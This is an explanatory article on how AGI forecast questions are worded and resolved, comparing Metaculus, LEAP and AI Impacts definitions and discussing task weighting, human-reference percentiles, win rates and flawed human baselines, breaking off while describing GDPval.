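# Defining AGI for forecast questions: how to compare AI with a human professional

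## What an AGI forecast question must settle, and how the main ones are worded

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that could match or exceed people across most intellectual work, unlike a system built for one job such as playing chess. People disagree about what exactly would count as AGI, but several organisations use forecast questions to collect predictions of when it will arrive. A forecast question consists of a written question about a future event and its resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine the answer. Forecasters answer with a probability ("30% by the end of 2030") or spread their probability over a range of dates. Reports usually quote the median of that spread, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened.

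Once the event occurs or the deadline passes, a judge resolves the question, which means checking whether the criteria were met and recording the answer. A common scoring rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. Forecasters do best by reporting what they really think, because someone who believes the chance is q and reports p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

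A forecaster's score means little until it is compared with other forecasters' scores, because some questions are far easier than others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of tomorrow's sunrise, which anyone can predict. A judge who settles one question arbitrarily therefore distorts the ranking of everyone who answered it.

If a question asks only "Will AGI exist by the end of 2030?", a forecaster might see two readings. She gives a 90% chance to the loose reading (an AI that handles most office tasks about as well as an ordinary employee) and 20% to the strict one (an AI that beats strong professionals in every line of work). If she thinks the judge is equally likely to choose either, her best forecast is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, which depends in large part on her guess about the judge's choice. A colleague who gives 55% on both readings reports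 the same number despite having quite different beliefs about AI. If the judge then chooses the strict reading and answers no, both score 0.3025, although she gave the strict event only 20% and would have scored 0.04 on a question that specified that reading.

Some forecast questions have had vague criteria. In Anthony's *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, on the forecasting platform Metaculus, people had to forecast "significant progress" on a test in which a machine must work out what a pronoun refers to. Seventy-two people answered, with a median of 33%, and the question resolved as "Ambiguous", which leaves forecasters without a score. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, was to resolve on whether "industry experts" agreed that it had happened. One commenter wanted to bet but declined, saying that industry experts are biased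 and that the question's author should define the criterion instead.

### What OpenAI's definition leaves open

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave the best-known definition of AGI in its 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The briefing *AGI* by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, quotes it alongside several rival definitions. A judge trying to resolve a forecast question with OpenAI's definition would get stuck almost immediately, though it works well enough as a statement of a company's goal.

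To apply the phrase "most economically valuable work", a judge has to decide which tasks to include and how to count them. Suppose an AI does all desk work and no manual work, and desk work earns 60% of all wages but takes up 45% of all working hours. The AI then does most of the work measured by wages but less than half measured by hours. "Humans" is also unclear, because the human reference, meaning the person or group that the AI must match or beat, could be an average adult, an average member of the occupation or the best people in it.

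The charter's sentence also leaves out the conditions of the comparison: what tools each side may use, how long each side has, and how much the AI may cost. It leaves out what each side knows about the workplace, too. An accountant with ten years at one firm knows its clients and habits, and an AI without that knowledge might outperform a new hire but not her. "Outperform" could mean better on average, better once in a public demonstration, or better nearly every time. The sentence also names no judge and sets no date. A judge must know whether AGI counts as having arrived when a system exists in a laboratory, when the public can see it, or when employers have handed over the work. The judge must also know which year's humans to compare it with, since people with newer tools get more done.

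An AGI forecast question must settle seven things: tasks, human reference, conditions, knowledge, reliability, judge and date. The rival definitions settle some of them. In a 2023 paper that METR summarises, Google DeepMind researchers make the human reference explicit by grading systems on five levels, from "Emerging" (on a par with unskilled people) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person). METR defines AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take several months, which partly specifies the tasks.

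Economic definitions are the easiest to check. METR lists two, $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10% a year, and an auditor or a statistical office could verify either. But profits also depend on prices, competition and how many firms choose to buy, so a system might have the required ability for years before it earned that much, and a company might earn that much with a system well short of AGI.

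Organisations that run AGI forecasts have mostly defined AGI in one of two other ways. Some use a short list of tests. Others compare the AI with human workers across all occupations, or all non-physical ones.

### Lists of tests

Metaculus opened question 3479 in 2020. It first ran under the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, tested, and publicly known of? and asked for "a single unified software system" that could pass four tests, "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human":

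- reliably pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chat programs;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, the pronoun test;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
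- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

To count as "unified", the system must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or report its progress during the game. This rules out four specialised programs packaged together. A public demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers settles the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he picks decide by majority. The resolution date is the day somebody first publicly describes the system and its capabilities, even if the judges only agree later that it qualified.

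A few months on, in August 2020, Metaculus opened a harder version, question 5121, now titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*, tested, and publicly announced? The four tests here need only be "completable by at least some humans", a much looser tie to any human reference. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the question, preserves the wording in full:

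- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask hard questions designed to expose the machine (the AI must do so "reliably", though a single demonstration is enough);
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions, when somebody supplies suitable robotic hardware;
- answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a large exam-style dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and 90% on average across subjects;
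- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only the first answer.

The exam clause has since changed. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* stores a copy of the Metaculus page from 15 March 2026, in which the 90% average remains but the 75% minimum per subject is gone. A system that scored 95% in 56 of the dataset's 57 subjects and 60% in the last would average about 94.4%, so it would fail the older clause but meet the newer one. Anyone who forecast under the older text and never returned to the question now has a forecast on a slightly different event.

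Both questions were still open in October 2026. The median forecast on Metaculus was then 3 September 2027 for question 3479, with the middle half of the forecast between September 2026 and November 2029. For question 5121, the median was 8 November 2030, with the middle half between March 2028 and October 2036. About 1,800 people had forecast on 3479 and 1,900 on 5121.

With a list of tests, an outsider can look at a transcript or a score and say whether the system passed. But the tests are only proxies for general intelligence, and they can be wrong in either direction. For example, they can keep a question open for reasons that have little to do with general intelligence. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), a thin second-hand summary, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, argued in February 2026 that AI had already met three of the four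 tests in question 3479 and that only the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* remained. Few people who use the word AGI have that game in mind. One bettor on Manifold's market about weak AGI had bet against it because of the game and the "unified system" clause, which were sound reasons for the bet but not evidence of how capable AI had become.

Mollick's tally would still not resolve the question if a model passed the Atari test. He credits the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the pronoun test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, but the criteria require one system that can do everything. A newer model might well pass all of those tests by itself, but somebody has to show it, or the developers have to state it.

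A system might also pass every test on a list and still not be something the list's author would call AGI. One Manifold user worried that a rigid model, unable to create novel capabilities for itself, might satisfy Metaculus question 5121, and opened a market called *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* The market price implied a 76% chance that the question is too weak, but only seven people had traded, so the figure is very weak evidence. The market will resolve on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that satisfies the question AGI, so checking whether the tests capture the concept still depends on his own judgement of it.

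### Comparisons across whole occupations

The most detailed occupation-wide wording comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing group of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments) called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, which defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions. First, it can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", in all sectors, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that those professionals perform, with human performance in 2025 as the standard. Second, running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

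This wording removes much of the charter's vagueness. It limits the tasks to non-physical ones, defines the human standard as a percentile, fixes the year of that standard and caps the AI's cost. In an occupation with 40 such tasks, the AI may fall short on four. If a lawyer charges $500 for a piece of work, the AI may cost up to $2,500. The wording still doesn't specify what the AI or the human may know about the employer, or what success rate "outperform" requires.

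AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses two questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives both in full. "High-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and at lower cost than people. For both questions, respondents should ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

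The table compares the five questions. The LEAP medians are conditional, for a reason that comes up below.

| Question | What the AI must do | Human reference | Cost and availability | How it resolves | Latest median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus 3479 | Four tests: chat, pronouns, SAT mathematics, one Atari game | Typical college-educated person | No cost limit; public description | Demonstration or developers' statement; a three-person vote if disputed | 3 September 2027 |
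| Metaculus 5121 | Four harder tests: adversarial chat, model car, exam questions, programming | "At least some humans" | No cost limit; public description | Demonstration, developers' statement or a three-person vote | 8 November 2030 |
| LEAP, AGI | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | 90th percentile professional, 2025 performance | Commercially available; at most 5 times human cost | More than half of the panel agreeing | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
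| AI Impacts, HLMI | Every task | "Human workers" | Cheaper than people; feasibility is enough | Never; a survey of opinion | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Every occupation | "Human workers" | Cheaper than people; feasibility is enough | Never; a survey of opinion | 2098 |

The occupation-wide questions are much closer to what people mean by AGI, but nobody could run the test they describe. If 400 occupations count as primarily non-physical and each has 20 tasks, the test requires 8,000 comparisons, each with a decent sample of professionals to locate the 90th percentile. With 30 people per task, the human side alone takes 240,000 trials. Requiring the AI to pass in "every" occupation adds a problem that more money would not fix. Suppose an AI does clear the bar in all 400 occupations, but each occupation's measurement has an independent 1% chance of failing it by mistake.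 The examiner should expect four false failures, and the AI's chance of passing all 400 is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%, so a judge who read the criterion literally would almost always reject a system that met it.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by asking whether more than 50% of its own panelists will agree that such a system exists. AI Impacts collects opinions and never resolves its questions. Limiting the comparison to one occupation and a few dozen tasks would also make it practical, but the question would no longer be about general intelligence.

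Even the organization that asks a detailed question can leave out details when summarizing it. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's own post describes the AGI timelines question as asking for the first year in which an AI product on the market beats "the top human performance" on the great majority of tasks in non-physical work. This description omits the cost ceiling, the 2025 standard and the requirement that the AI qualify in every occupation. It also replaces the 90th percentile of human professionals with the best one. In a profession of 10,000 people, about 1,000 are at or above the 90th percentile. A panelist who had the footnote's version in mind would be forecasting a noticeably different event, in which the AI must beat a higher human standard but doesn't have to do so in every occupation.

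### How far wording moves the date

The two Metaculus medians, taken at the same time, are a little over three years apart. Question 5121 has more demanding tests, so one would expect its date to be later. The gap was much wider in October 2022, when the medians were 2028 and 2040, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Over the next four years, the median for the easier list of tests barely moved, while the median for the harder list came forward by about ten years.

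Median forecasts also change when a question's wording does not. The median for Question 3479 was 23 June 2028 in a Metaculus listing from June 2026, more than nine months later than its October value. The median for Question 5121 was April 2030 in February 2025, September 2032 in March 2026 and November 2030 in October 2026. News and changes in who is forecasting can shift a median by a couple of years, so measuring the effect of wording requires answers from the same people at about the same time.

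Hadshar's post comes close to that. In 2022 the Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters worked on long-range questions for four months. One question used a list of tests that borrows from both Metaculus questions (an adversarial Turing test, exam questions, programming and *Montezuma's Revenge*), and the superforecasters' median date was 2060. Another asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave that a 20.5% chance by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100. The definition in a survey after the tournament was cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour, or an equally profound transformation, and superforecasters gave that a 13% chance by 2070.

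Superforecasters from one tournament gave even odds to AI passing a list of tests by 2060 and about one chance in eight to labour substitution by 2070. The experts showed the same pattern, with a median of 2046 for the test list and 25% for labour substitution by 2070. The comparison is imperfect because about 30 superforecasters answered the tournament questions and 78 answered the later survey, which offered no incentives and involved no discussion. But the survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, around and after the release of ChatGPT, which should, if anything, have raised its numbers.

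LEAP's 2026 wave shows a similar contrast. The panel also forecast when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks in METR's benchmark that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030, twenty years before the panel's date for AGI.

A careful forecaster should give different dates for passing four tests, completing a day's programming and replacing all human labour, because they are different events. The differences need not involve a mistake, but reporting each date as a forecast of "AGI" is misleading.

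AI Impacts' two questions are a stranger case, because they look almost like the same event. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, then machines that do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should be feasible no later than HLMI. The forecasts run the other way, by decades:

| Survey round | HLMI, 50% date | Full automation of labour, 50% date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
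| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The figures up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts published the 2024 round, the newest in the series, in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The round's two dates appear in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. Researchers answered in December 2024, so their answers were already 21 months old at publication. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied. It thinks people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

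Nobody has established why the gap exists. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know, and according to Portfolio, the 2024 report offers no firmer explanation, though it mentions differences in definition and question format as partial causes. Different people answered the two questions in 2023 (1,714 on HLMI and 774 on full automation), so the gap does not mean that any respondent gave contradictory answers. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from one group holding different views about AI.

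The questions also differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only people who saw the HLMI question first were told to assume that human science continues without major disruption. Only those who saw the automation question first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is especially hard to automate seems quite likely to lead people to forecast a later date. Respondents may also feel that a job involves more than its separate tasks, such as deciding what needs doing and answering for the result, in which case the questions describe different events. The published results cannot separate these explanations.

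The gap between the two forecasts also depends on which probability is compared. In 2023 the aggregate forecast put the 10% dates at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation, ten years apart, against 69 years at the 50% mark. Part of that difference may come from how the forecasts were calculated. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers before averaging. The 50% date for full automation, 2116, is 93 years out, well past the last year those respondents usually considered, so it depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts, stresses that both fitting the curves and combining them take judgement.

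The format of the answer affects forecasts even when the definition is identical. People who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% date for HLMI 34 years away, while people who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

The gap is good evidence that researchers' dates for human-level AI shift a lot with seemingly small changes in a question's wording. It is not evidence that machines will do every task half a century before they can do every job. Question writers also can't use it as a general correction, for example by adding 56 years whenever a question says "occupation".

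Comparisons between separate surveys are weaker still. LEAP's AGI question is easier than HLMI in that it leaves out physical work, allows failure on 10% of tasks and lets the AI cost up to five times as much as a human. Yet the LEAP experts' date is later, 2050 compared with 2042 for HLMI. LEAP's question is harder in other ways, because it sets a higher human standard and requires a product on the market and the agreement of a majority of the panel. Its respondents are also different people, who answered 16 months later. Any of these differences could explain why LEAP's date is later.

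The LEAP date needs one more adjustment before anyone sets it beside the others. It is conditional on the event happening before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80%. Multiplying the two puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. For an overall chance of 50% one has to go to the point where the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%. The experts' median is 2050 and their 75% date is 2065, so a straight line between them puts that point at around 2057. (Medians across a panel do not multiply exactly, so this is a rough figure.)

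A loose definition comes from an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. The survey defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. By that definition, 22.3% said that AGI already existed. The sample is small and the respondents are not LEAP's, but "a wide range of tasks" is also a far lower bar than 90% of tasks in every occupation. Some of those researchers could say that AGI exists today by Cybernews' definition and also accept LEAP's date of 2050 without contradiction.

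These differences are easy to miss because different definitions share a label. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports a survey Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". An AI that equalled the typical accountant, at the same price, and failed completely in a third of professions could meet that definition. It would fall far short of AI Impacts' definition, which requires AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the 69-year gap from the 2023 survey with the Müller and Bostrom definition, although the researchers in that survey were asked about every task. The substituted definition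 makes the gap look sensible, since matching typical people in most professions ought to come long before automating all labour. Under the definition the researchers were given, the gap remains unexplained.

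## Choosing the tasks and the human reference

Judging LEAP's condition that an AI must qualify in "every primarily non-physical occupation" requires a list of occupations and the tasks in each. The US Department of Labor publishes both in O\*NET, a free database that breaks hundreds of occupations into short task statements and rates each task for relevance, importance and frequency. If a question specifies one O\*NET release, the judge doesn't have to invent a list, and nobody can add or drop tasks while the question is open.

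The writer must still decide which occupations count as non-physical. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) drew this line in *GDPval*, an OpenAI paper that introduces a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of the same name. They took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP and looked in each for the occupations with the highest total wages. They had GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, label every O\*NET task as digital or not, and kept an occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its weighted total. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

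OpenAI's 60% cut-off includes some jobs that few people would call desk work, such as recreation workers, shipping clerks and police supervisors. LEAP doesn't give a number for "primarily", so a judge might read it as "more than half" and include an occupation at 55%, which OpenAI's rule leaves out. Because LEAP's AI must qualify in every occupation, one borderline job could decide the question. Any sensible cut-off excludes bricklayers and cooks. LEAP also excludes the physical tasks within the remaining jobs, so an AI could qualify as a police supervisor without being able to attend a crime scene.

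### What "90% of tasks" counts

An AI that beats accountants on 18 of their 20 tasks meets a 90% threshold if every task counts equally. But suppose the two tasks it fails, interviewing clients and sorting out disputed accounts, take up 35% of accountants' time. The AI then covers only 65% of their working hours.

Within one occupation, weighting tasks by pay gives the same result as weighting them by hours if every hour earns the same wage. Patwardhan and colleagues, for instance, price a task by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage, so a task's share of the dollars equals its share of the hours. The two weightings give different results only when a question combines tasks from several occupations, as OpenAI's charter does.

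When every task counts equally, the score also depends on how finely the list divides the work. An AI that fails three tasks out of 20 scores 85%. If a new edition of the list splits "prepare tax returns" into 11 kinds of return, all of which the AI can do, it fails three out of 30 and scores 90%.

O\*NET's ratings offer a rough compromise. For the GDPval weights, Patwardhan and colleagues divided each rating by its maximum (7 for frequency, 5 for importance, 100 for relevance) and averaged the three. If two tasks both have a relevance of 90, a constant but minor one (frequency 7, importance 3) gets (1 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3 = 0.83, and a rare but vital one (frequency 1, importance 5) gets (0.14 + 1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.68. The rare task gets 82% of the constant task's weight, although people may spend a hundred times as many hours on the constant task.

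Counting tasks by the hours they take is probably best for a question about economic effects, since it measures how much of the working week an AI could take over. O\*NET rates how often workers do each task but doesn't record hours, so the question writer would have to survey workers and publish each task's share of hours when the question opens. A writer with no budget for a survey can count each task equally and attach the exact list.

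### Work that only a person may do

Some tasks require a human by law. In many places, only a licensed lawyer may sign a court filing and only a licensed auditor an audit opinion. Other tasks require a human by their nature, as when a grieving family wants a person to lead the funeral. AI Impacts told its respondents to set such cases aside, but anyone writing a question with a percentage threshold has to specify whether these tasks count in the total.

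If tasks legally reserved for licensed people are counted, they can prevent the question from ever resolving yes. Suppose three of an occupation's 20 tasks require a licensed professional's signature. An AI that does the other 17 perfectly reaches 85%, and no improvement in AI can raise that to 90%. Forecasters would then be predicting changes in licensing law, and under LEAP's "every occupation" rule, one heavily licensed occupation would be enough to keep the question from resolving yes.

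Dropping the tasks avoids that problem but excludes too much. An audit opinion rests on a long piece of professional judgement, and the law reserves only the signature for a person. A better rule for legally reserved work is to ask whether a licensed professional would sign the AI's work without changing it. Dropping tasks makes more sense when the work is human by nature, because such work often has no product that can be judged separately from the person. The writer should still name those tasks in advance, because "clients prefer a person" could cover most of sales, teaching and care, and clients may change their minds.

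### Adults or professionals

Two recent proposals for defining AGI measure AI against adults in general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI and a large sample of people, then reporting the percentage of people the AI outperforms on each faculty. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the US). The plan has not yet produced results.

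In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They adapt psychologists' tests of people into a list of tasks that such an adult can typically do, but don't propose a sample of people or a percentile. They deliberately leave out specialised economic know-how, and describe their target as human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI". An AI can earn up to ten points in each of ten areas, for a total score from 0% to 100%. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, and neither earns any points for storing new long-term memories.

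To apply DeepMind's reference, a judge needs a human baseline (the measured performance of actual people on the same tasks), and the answer depends on the sample of people tested. The Hendrycks reference requires only the AI's results, but the judge has to trust that well-educated adults can do the listed tasks.

A judge can't use either reference to determine whether an AI can do an accountant's job. A representative sample of adults contains few accountants, and the typical adult can't consolidate the accounts of a corporate group. A system could beat nearly everyone in the sample at that task and still be useless to an accounting firm. An AI that did every office job well by keeping written notes might still lose points for memory in Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring. Both references suit a question about general mental ability, but a question about work has to take its human reference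 from people who do that work.

The median professional is the easiest human reference to identify, and probably the most relevant to an employer, who is usually deciding whether to hire another ordinary member of the profession. However, an AI at the median performs worse than half the profession, and many people would hesitate to say that it "outperforms humans". Using the 90th percentile instead leaves a margin for the parts of the job that tests miss, but it requires testing many more people.

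The best professional in the world is a workable reference in chess, where everyone has a rating, but in few other fields. Nobody knows who the world's best insurance adjuster is, and whoever is best at one task is unlikely to be best at another. A sample's top score also tends to rise as the sample grows. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile for their highest example because it is hard to put error bars on a maximum.

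Whichever level the writer picks, "professional" needs a boundary. The 90th percentile of everyone with the job title, including people in their first year, is lower than the 90th percentile of people with four years' experience, which was GDPval's minimum. (Whether those people already know the employer is a separate choice.)

"The 90th percentile professional" could also mean either one person who ranks at the 90th percentile overall or the 90th percentile score on each task. These standards can differ a lot because strong professionals aren't equally strong at everything. If overall standing has a correlation of 0.5 with performance on any single task, and both follow a normal distribution, someone at the 90th percentile overall (1.28 standard deviations above average) is typically only 0.64 standard deviations above average on a given task, which is the 74th percentile. An AI at the 80th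 percentile on every task would beat that person on most tasks but fall short of the 90th percentile score on all of them. LEAP's wording fits either reading. The per-task version is easier to judge because nobody has to decide who the 90th percentile professional is.

### The breadth objection

No person could pass a test that covers every occupation. If someone needed only four years to become competent in each of GDPval's 44 occupations, learning them all would take 176 years. Critics therefore argue that an occupation-wide question describes superintelligence rather than AGI, because a definition of AGI should include people, the standard example of general intelligence.

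The objection also applies to tests that look modest, because requiring breadth raises the standard even when each part requires only median performance. One profile that Burnell and colleagues describe is a system above the human median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only 1 person in 1,024 would meet that standard. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only 1 person in 11 would meet it.

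The usual reply is that the economic effects people want to forecast depend on this breadth. When a machine takes over one occupation, the workers can move to others, as people have done many times before. They can't if the same machine, or others as cheap, can do the other desk jobs too. An accountant who retrains as a lawyer stops working as an accountant, but a company can run copies of one AI in both jobs at the same time. The AI would be replacing a profession full of people, each competent at one thing, so it is fair to compare it with the profession.

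The reply is a convincing defence of the question but a weaker defence of the label "AGI". Humans are general because they can learn almost any one job, and a test across all occupations doesn't measure that. A question writer interested in generality could pick an occupation at random, give the AI the training materials a newcomer would get, and ask whether it performs as well as the median worker after a set period. A question writer interested in labour markets should keep the full range of occupations but consider requiring a lower percentile. Firms don't need every employee to be at the 90th percentile, so an AI at the median in every occupation would probably have much larger economic effects than one at the 99th percentile in half of them.

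### Percentiles, sample sizes and win rates

Announcements that an AI "beat human experts" are often based on a handful of experts, which is too few to show much about the top of a profession. Among n professionals picked at random, the best is on average at the n/(n + 1) quantile of the profession, and the chance that at least one is above the 90th percentile is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Professionals picked at random | Average percentile of the best one | Chance that the best one is above the 90th percentile |
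|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 10% |
| 2 | 67th | 19% |
| 5 | 83rd | 41% |
| 10 | 91st | 65% |
| 29 | 97th | 95% |

An AI that beats two randomly chosen accountants has beaten the better of the two, who is on average at the 67th percentile. There is about an 80% chance that neither accountant is in the top 10%. Even with ten accountants, there is about a one-in-three chance that none is in the top 10%.

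Estimating the 90th percentile directly takes a bigger sample. Out of 30 people, the third-best is at the 90th percentile on average, but with a standard deviation of about 5 points. In one sample that person might really be at the 82nd percentile and in the next at the 96th. (All this assumes that one attempt reveals a person's true rank. An off day adds more error.)

Many evaluations report a win rate instead of a percentile, meaning how often judges prefer the AI's work to a professional's. Against randomly chosen professionals, the median professional would win 50% of the time, so a 50% win rate does not mean "expert level". Someone at the 90th percentile whose work never varied in quality would win 90% of the time, since nine out of ten opponents are worse.

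The quality of a professional's work varies from piece to piece. Suppose skill across the profession is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the quality of each piece varies normally around its maker's skill, also with a standard deviation of 1. A professional at the 90th percentile of skill is 1.28 above the mean. The difference in quality between their work and a random opponent's then has a mean of 1.28 and a variance of 3, with 1 from the opponent's unknown skill and 1 from the noise in each person's work. The professional's chance of winning is Φ(1.28/√3) = Φ(0.74), or about 77%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

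A 50% win rate is far too low a threshold for 90th percentile performance. A 90% win rate is too high when the noise is this large, because it requires a skill 1.28 × √3 = 2.22 standard deviations above the mean, which is nearly the 99th percentile. Question writers can't convert a win rate into a percentile without an estimate of the noise, so they should set the threshold in one or the other and use that measure throughout.

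### How human baselines go wrong

All this arithmetic assumes that the people in the baseline are a fair sample doing their best on the same tasks as the AI. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 review of human baselines in AI evaluations, in which Kevin Wei and colleagues found that this is often untrue. The common faults were small samples, samples of whoever was easy to reach, different test items for humans and models, and no statement of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites the same review for another fault, that developers claim a model scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were.

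Convenience samples are hard to correct by adding more people. *PICon* (2026), a test of whether chatbots that play a character stay consistent, compares the chatbots with 63 people recruited by snowball sampling, in which each participant brings in acquaintances. The sample leaned towards Korean nationals. The researchers stopped recruiting once the averages had stabilised, but they acknowledge that the method still limits how representative the group is. A stable average can still be wrong, because the average of a skewed sample also stabilises as the sample grows.

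Weak incentives usually make human participants score below their ability. If participants would average 80% on a four-option test when trying, but a fifth of them get a flat fee and click at random, the human baseline falls to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 25% = 69%. An AI that scores 75% then appears to outperform the humans, even though they would have averaged 80% if they had all tried.

Dropping failures makes the human professionals look better than they are. If ten engineers attempt a task, four give up and the report covers only the six who finished, the human success rate looks like 100% instead of 60%. Testing people and the AI on different items can bias the comparison in either direction. A tester who gives people a shorter version of the exam to save money may have left out the hard questions or the easy ones.

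An average may also not be enough to resolve a question about the 90th percentile. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Romero and colleagues put the average for domain experts at about 70%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports 96% for Astra. The model clearly scores above the average expert, but a judge cannot tell from the average what the top tenth of experts would score.

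Romero and colleagues try to correct skewed samples by calculation. They took public test items with known human success rates, mostly from school tests and reasoning tests, and asked language models to estimate what share of the world's population would get each item right, given who had sat the test. They place the items on a logarithmic scale, L = −log_B(p), where p is that share. With B = 10, only 1 person in 100 can solve an item at level 2. When they fitted B separately for each ability, B was about 5 for knowledge and 17 for attention. At those values, about 1 person in 130 would solve a level 3 knowledge item, but only 1 in 4,900 would solve a level 3 attention item, so the same level can mean very different difficulty for different abilities.

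To check the estimates, they had the models predict a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as its younger members. On ICAR, an open reasoning test, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while the subgroups' unadjusted results were off by nearly 7. On TIMSS, a school test that many countries use, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true figures at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The unadjusted subgroup results correlated at about 0.83, so the adjustment seems to have made the ranking of the items worse on that test. The method is promising for comparisons with humanity as a whole, where no proper sample exists, but it can't replace recruiting accountants for a question about accountants.

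A forecast question can guard against bad human baselines by excluding results published without a description of the baseline. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but its requirements are easy to apply to other tests. A report should describe the human participants and how the testers recruited them, give their results, explain what the testers did to help them perform well, and list any differences between their test and the AI's.

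### Reading GDPval's scores

GDPval is the best-known attempt to compare AI with professionals across many occupations, so forecasters are likely to cite it when an AGI question comes up for resolution. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each occupation. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. These professionals averaged 14 years of experience, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Other experts from the same occupation compare the AI's product with the human's, without being told which is which, and choose a winner or declare a tie. For the published results, each model attempted each task three times, and three graders compared every attempt with the human's work.

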